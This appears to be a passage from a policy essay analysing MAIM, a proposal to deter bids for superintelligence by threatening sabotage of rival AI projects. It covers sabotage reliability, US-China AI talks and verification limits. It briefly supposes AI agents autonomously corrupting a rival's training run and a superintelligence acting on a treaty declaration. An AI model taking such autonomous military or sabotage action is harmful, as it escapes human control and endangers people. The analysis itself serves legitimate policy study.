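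Inspections would help with much of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments "the leverage to demand transparency measures". MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't believably threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect them. Abecassis thinks the only way out is to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, which he compares to blackmail. The reply describes a gradual process that starts with spying and vague threats and becomes more precise through talks. Arms control developed somewhat like that, but it took years, and missile silos were much easier to count than research projects are to judge.

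### Would sabotage be enough?

Rehman and colleagues object that a government that gives up its project suffers "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", so it may as well try. The threshold used earlier for nuclear threats, G/(G + C), is much higher for sabotage. Nuclear retaliation makes the loss C enormous, but a sabotaged government mainly loses the money and time it has put into the project. If dominance (G) is worth 1 and the lost investment (C) is 0.05, sabotage must have at least a 95 percent chance of working to deter the government.

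MIRI doubts that any form of sabotage is that reliable. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and they can rebuild or move. The Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has observed, players representing the United States and China repeatedly used sabotage. It slowed both countries' projects but stopped neither, though he admits that the sample is small.

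Hendrycks and Khoja argue that delay is still useful. They hope to hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can verify an agreement. A rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and if it also refused to talk, its intentions would be clear to other governments. They do not believe that a state would persist against such a response. They may be right, but slowing a rival that has ignored the threat is a weaker result than the one they described in March, in which no power would dare to try.

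A government could make the threat more frightening by extending it to targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI points out that this would turn deterrence by denial, in which the rival expects to fail, into deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing, but argues that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects were so resistant to spies and cyberattacks that only the threat of missile attacks remained.

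Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this danger with an escalation ladder. A government would start with small acts of sabotage, and they say that if all other communication failed, the rival would learn from these acts that it had crossed a line. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whether or not he knows who is responsible. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an unexplained failure in a data center makes an ambitious project less attractive, but the developer cannot learn from it whose line he crossed or what he should stop doing. A saboteur who wants to send a message has to reveal himself, and then he risks retaliation. Planners of limited nuclear options had a related problem, though the victim of even a small nuclear strike would have known that someone had attacked him.

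Delaney estimates the probability that the whole argument holds, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. If it does attack, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The estimates are personal judgments and the result is sensitive to them, since 80 percent at each step would give 51 percent.

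### Proposals since MAIM

The debate over MAIM was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) referred readers to both the MAIM proposal and its critics for differing views. Several critics had by then suggested alternatives.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can see factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge a research project, and an attack at that stage would leave more time to correct mistakes. The drawback is that the threat would also cover much harmless AI. Abecassis's line can't yet serve as a rule because he does not say how many chips in one place would be too many.

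Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington would make the promise part of its public doctrine. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment would justify a war. He gives no wording for the promise, and concedes that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, therefore also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all the ability to withstand attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without slowing American progress.

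The two schools would interpret the same construction project in opposite ways. Under Mazarr's plan, a country that disperses its data centers and protects them from attack makes war less tempting. To Hendrycks and Khoja, a rival that does this while refusing to negotiate has confirmed its "belligerent intentions". A Chinese analyst looking at a heavily protected American data center could not tell from the building which doctrine its owners followed. A public statement of the doctrine could help, if Beijing had reason to believe it.

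The most recent proposal, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, October 13, 2026), comes closest to a general rule. It suggests a public agreement covering any country that gains an advantage by breaking an AI treaty. The others would declare that such gains should be "punished more than would be proportionate". This sets a minimum penalty but leaves open how anyone could punish a country that had already won a decisive lead. Part of Manheim's answer is that a future superintelligence created by violating the treaty could also read the declaration and learn from it how to remedy the violation.

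## What stands behind a declared AI deterrent

Historians can learn from declassified papers who would have carried out the American nuclear threat of 1962, on whose orders, with which weapons and after what provocation. Those questions have few answers for MAIM, the 2025 proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

| Question | American nuclear threat, late 1962 | MAIM, late 2026 |
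|---|---|---|
| Who would act? | Strategic Air Command, the Navy and overseas commands | Probably cyber commands and intelligence agencies |
| Under what orders? | SIOP-63, once the president gave the word | No published orders |
| With what means? | Bombers, land-based missiles and Polaris submarines | Cyberattacks, sabotage, perhaps air or missile strikes |
| At what trigger? | A major attack on the United States or its allies, or clear warning of one | An "intelligence recursion" that nobody has defined exactly |

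The first argument that preparations stand behind MAIM is an inference. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a cyber command "does not need much excuse" to develop attacks on AI data centers, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is its job even in quiet times. They also think we should assume that Chinese analysts see the importance of AI as clearly as American ones do. Both points are plausible, but they establish only that some officers have probably studied the problem. Deterrence also requires that someone with the authority to order an attack has decided, at least provisionally, when to order it.

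An American president could give that order as a covert CIA operation or as a secret military operation in cyberspace. The CIA operation requires a signed finding, which goes to the intelligence committees of Congress. Congress exempted the military operation from that requirement in 2018 by classing such operations as traditional military activity. A foreign government would normally not see the paperwork for either.

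### No declaration and no known plan

Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a doctrine like MAIM. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, both from July 2025, do not threaten to attack a foreign AI project or name a level of AI that would justify an attack. The American plan calls for tighter controls on chip exports and for testing Chinese models, which are ways to compete with a rival.

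Academic writing can make MAIM, a private proposal that no diplomat negotiated, sound more official than it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines arms control for military AI as a set of "diplomatic frameworks" and gives MAIM as a prominent example.

During the Cold War, the declaratory-employment gap was the difference between a government's public statements and its secret war plans. A government that announced an AI deterrent might have no plan at all. The closest nuclear case is Schlesinger's announcement of limited options in January 1974, nearly two years before a war plan contained them. But the United States already had thousands of weapons and an existing plan, so a Soviet leader who ignored the speech would still have run an enormous risk. Ignoring an AI threat with no plan behind it might carry very little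 risk for a Chinese or American leader.

A president who makes a public threat without preparing to carry it out also risks having to improvise. Breaking into a well-guarded network can take months of preparation, while an air force can attack a building at a known location on much shorter notice. If the president felt bound by his own words, in what Sagan calls the commitment trap, he could find that only the violent options were ready.

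The lack of a published plan is weak evidence that none exists. The SIOP was about thirteen years old when it first appeared in the press, as far as the National Security Archive has found. More recently, in October 2012, President Obama signed a secret directive telling officials to draw up a list of foreign targets for possible cyberattacks, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked it the following June. A similar list of Chinese or American data centers could exist. If so, there is a plan without a declaration, the reverse of Schlesinger's gap, and the plan cannot deter a rival who does not suspect it exists.

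### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China have talked about AI and weapons since 2024, though not about stopping each other's AGI projects. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, they agreed to this in a 90-minute meeting in Lima, after months of China reportedly resisting any nuclear arms talks. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the agreement to a year of "grinding diplomacy".

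Both accounts call the result an agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a looser arrangement in which neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce this position.

This makes the statement easier to believe than McNamara's offer to spare cities, because neither side needed the other to reciprocate and so neither gained much by lying. It also means the statement changed little. A government with a system like the Soviet Dead Hand could have signed the same statement, arguing that a human has to unlock the system first.

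Talks resumed under Trump in May 2026, at a summit in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors". He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and said Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). Later that month Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he wanted guardrails but also wanted to "maintain an advantage", and acknowledged a "competing tension" between the two (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*).

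Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced the first written commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version alongside it. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a gathering of Pacific governments. The fullest Chinese account of that meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The main American account of what they agreed about military AI is Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, covered in a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

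| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next "by November"; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human being involved | AI must always remain under human control; nothing about military decisions |

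The September versions agree on substance but differ over the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses the phrase. The difference matters because the new name invites a misunderstanding. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not concern systems far more capable than people, which are the subject of MAIM.

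The dialogue grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), published two days before the September texts came out, reported a statement by China's commerce ministry that the first session took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent, a finance official, had led the American work on the incident channel. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also treats the AI channel and the military talks as separate. A crisis set off by sabotage of a data center would presumably concern both.

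A few days after the summit, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but regarded the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

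Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teletype link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Under MAIM, Beijing might ask why a Chinese data center was failing for no obvious reason. If the United States was responsible, the American official would have to lie, refuse to answer or admit an attack. A lie would probably ruin the channel for real accidents, while an admission would deliver the warning that an escalation ladder depends on but also give Beijing a reason to retaliate.

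After Shenzhen the two accounts diverged more seriously. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Reuters story that AsiaOne carried cites only his interview for this, not a written text. In the Chinese account, Xi said both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He did not say this included weapons, though a reader could take it that way. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that Trump warned in the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

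Bessent said at one point in the interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but at another he limited the rule to a "major military operation". The difference matters for AI deterrence because a team of AI agents that quietly corrupted a rival's training run would be making military decisions, but few officers would call the result a major operation. Under the narrower wording, nobody would have to approve each step.

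The Chinese account of the talks does not mention the rule Bessent described, so Beijing could later deny having made the promise without contradicting its own account. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, and diplomats sometimes leave an understanding unwritten so that both leaders can accept it.

### Capabilities that lose value when shown

A government can parade a missile through its capital to show its enemies that the missile exists, and they can do little about it. But if Washington proved to Beijing that it had secret access to a particular data center's network and could shut the center down, Chinese engineers would look for the way in and close it. A government that relies on sabotage therefore cannot make its threat believable without losing the means to carry it out.

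Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, winter 2019–20) that a state's choice to reveal or conceal a military capability depends largely on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how well the adversary could respond if it knew. Their evidence comes from the late Cold War. The U.S. Navy let Moscow see that it could hunt Soviet missile submarines, which the Soviet Union could not quickly make safe. But American officials concealed Canopy Wing, a program for interfering with Soviet military communications, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. The Soviets learned of it anyway from documents that James Hall, an American soldier, sold to East German intelligence.

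To illustrate their first condition, suppose that each secret route into a rival's AI project has an 80 percent chance of disabling it, independently of the others, and that the rival closes any route the saboteur reveals.

| Ways in | Chance of success if all stay secret | Chance after revealing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 96% |

In the earlier sabotage example, where dominance was worth 1 and a wrecked project meant a loss of 0.05, the rival would hold back only if it expected sabotage to succeed at least 95 percent of the time. A government with three ways into the rival's project can reveal one and still meet that threshold. If it has two, revealing one leaves it below the threshold, and if it has only one, revealing it leaves no means of sabotage.

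Revealing a way in is also a credible signal, since a government with only one would hardly give it up. A rival who sees one can reasonably suspect that there are others. This reasoning fails if the government was about to lose its access anyway, for instance because the rival was replacing its software, since a bluffer would then lose almost nothing by revealing it. It is also generous to assume that the ways in are independent, because those into the same network often depend on the same software, and engineers who find one will search for more.

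Hidden access can disappear without anyone revealing it on purpose. For years, the National Security Agency used a tool known as EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, apparently after the agency warned it that someone had stolen the tool. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Many owners still had not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world. Revealed access may therefore keep some value against a careless victim, but a government is unlikely to be careless in guarding its most important AI project.

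Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers as a "tame" technical problem, one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success, and signaling intent as a harder, "wicked" problem. But the two are connected, because the best proof of intent would be to reveal the attack, which might then have to be prepared again from scratch.

### Public American cyber doctrine

American officials have made threats about cyberspace for fifteen years without solving this problem. In a 2011 strategy, the White House said the United States would respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as it would to any other threat. It described no weapons and set no threshold, much as Dulles in 1954 left the means and place of retaliation to America's choosing.

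In 2018 the Pentagon shifted its emphasis from threatening a response to "defending forward", which meant disrupting hostile operations at their source. A classified order the same year made it easier for the secretary of defense to approve such operations without going to the president each time. In the public summary of its 2023 cyber strategy, the Pentagon concluded from experience that cyber capabilities held in reserve, or used on their own, do little to deter.

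That judgment counts against MAIM, whose early steps consist largely of cyber capabilities held in reserve. But the Pentagon was thinking of hackers and military rivals, not of a government deciding whether to gamble on a project worth billions. A developer who fears that someone may corrupt months of work has a more specific worry than a government thinking about cyberattacks in general. Hendrycks and Khoja can also reply that they would combine cyberattacks with other means, but those include physical attacks, which are much more likely to start a war.

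A government can also hint at what it has without giving details. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American operators had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid. Officials at the National Security Council told the paper they had no security concerns about the details it planned to print, so some of them may have wanted Moscow to read the story. Trump then denied the report and accused the paper of something close to treason. A Russian analyst left with an anonymous leak and a presidential denial would have learned most by searching the grid for the code.

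### What a rival would read instead of words

The Soviet officers Hines interviewed gave more weight to missiles than to speeches. A Chinese analyst trying to judge American intentions about AGI has no missiles to count, but can watch what Washington restricts, what American companies build and who breaks into Chinese networks.

Chip controls are the clearest evidence because they are public and cost American companies sales, so Washington would probably not impose them unless it meant to slow China down. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying afterward that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best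 defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the disputes over chips remained open.

An official in Beijing could explain all this in at least two ways. Washington might want to keep both countries from racing to superintelligence, or it might want to get there first. The controls fit the second explanation better, because they slow only China. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* found that some American specialists thought safety talks required keeping or tightening the controls, while others thought the talks required loosening them.

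Satellites can photograph a data center and its power lines, but the images don't show what the chips inside are used for. The same chips can answer customers' questions one week and run automated AI research the next. Soviet analysts had a similar difficulty with American missiles that could have served for either a first or a second strike, and they usually assumed the worst. They did know that the missiles belonged to the government, which may be less clear for a data center.

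Intrusions may be the most alarming evidence. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage in a crisis, since these networks held little worth spying on. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Americans at a meeting in Geneva that December took Chinese officials' remarks as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan.

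If the Americans understood correctly, China had found a way to make a covert threat believable without announcing it, by hinting at the purpose of an intrusion after the victim had discovered it. But the victim spent the months between the discovery and the hint removing the hackers. An intrusion's purpose would be even less clear in an AI laboratory. A laboratory has far more secrets than a water company, so a hacker inside its network might be stealing a model, measuring its progress or preparing to destroy it. The spying that MAIM requires would therefore look much like preparation for an attack.

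American companies' statements about their own plans matter too. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to deter an intelligence recursion, but they write that most leading AI companies are planning for one. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead in AI might become "a durable advantage". If the American government declared a recursion to be a red line without also restraining its own companies, a Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the line did not apply to them.

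### Would a published threshold help?

A government that published the point at which it would act might prevent a war that neither side wanted. Without that warning, a rival could run an experiment that brought an attack, though it had meant no challenge. Writing the threshold down would also force officials to agree on it. In 1973, the NSSM 169 group found that top American officials had not done this for limited nuclear war. A declaration can also start people thinking, as Schlesinger's did in the Soviet General Staff.

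But the rival might not take the threshold seriously. Any government that fears losing the race wants its competitors to slow down, whether or not it would attack them, so a declaration alone, like Dulles's, does little to show which governments are bluffing. A rival can also learn from a precise threshold how far it can safely go. It could run many projects that each stopped just below the threshold, and the government that set it would have to allow them or attack over something it had implied was acceptable.

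The rival might also take the threshold as cover for an attempt at dominance. Khrushchev interpreted McNamara's offer to spare cities as preparation for a larger and more usable arsenal. Chinese officials have at least as much reason to suspect an American promise to attack any project that reaches a recursion first, since the US treasury secretary says that keeping the American lead is of the utmost importance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of aggression by arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. They expect international opinion to accept this, as it accepted mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may happen, but each government would still have to decide which of them was making a bid for dominance.

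The threshold would be most believable if the government that announced it accepted the same limit at home and let others verify its compliance. McNamara's case against missile defense would have been stronger in Moscow if he had not announced an American system in the same speech. An AI limit would constrain the leading country most, so that country's acceptance of one would be evidence that it was sincere. For the same reason, it is unlikely to offer such a limit while it thinks it can win.

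### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Henry Kissinger, who had pressed for limited nuclear options under Nixon, compared nuclear weapons with AI in a 2023 article with the political scientist Graham Allison. The article, as Fujimoto and Benz summarize it, lists three differences. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead that of AI. Nuclear weapons are physical and need large industrial plants, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. Nuclear weapons also developed more slowly, over decades, which gave negotiators time to keep up.

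The second difference is smaller than it looks for the most advanced models, because they need enormous data centers. The first has become more important. McNamara and the Air Force disagreed about how many missiles to buy, but both worked for the president. An American president who promised Beijing that the United States would not attempt a recursion would be making a promise about companies he does not run. He would need laws or contracts to keep it, and inspectors who understood the companies' work. The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies, but outsiders have fewer ways to find out how it uses that power.

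Arms control also depended on things that both sides could count. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that inspectors could not reliably tell apart from the outside. The 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, so experts built a detector that identified each missile by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. According to Fujimoto and Benz, nobody has an equivalent for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

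Counting chips would be easier, but it would miss better algorithms, an objection Arnold raised to MAIM. Neither government could prove to the other that it had no secret improvement. Soviet and American negotiators argued about which weapons to include in their totals, but they did not have to wonder whether a missile had become ten times more powerful overnight.

Time may be the hardest of these problems. Diplomats took a year to produce one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, a policy both governments already favored. The leading laboratories release several generations of models in a year, so even if a threshold looks distant when talks begin, both countries could cross it before they agree on its wording.

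Partly for this reason, Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal AI arms control. They point to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. The September 2026 incident channel is a measure of this kind. It can work without a count of forces or a definition of superintelligence, though the two governments would still have to decide what they are willing to report.
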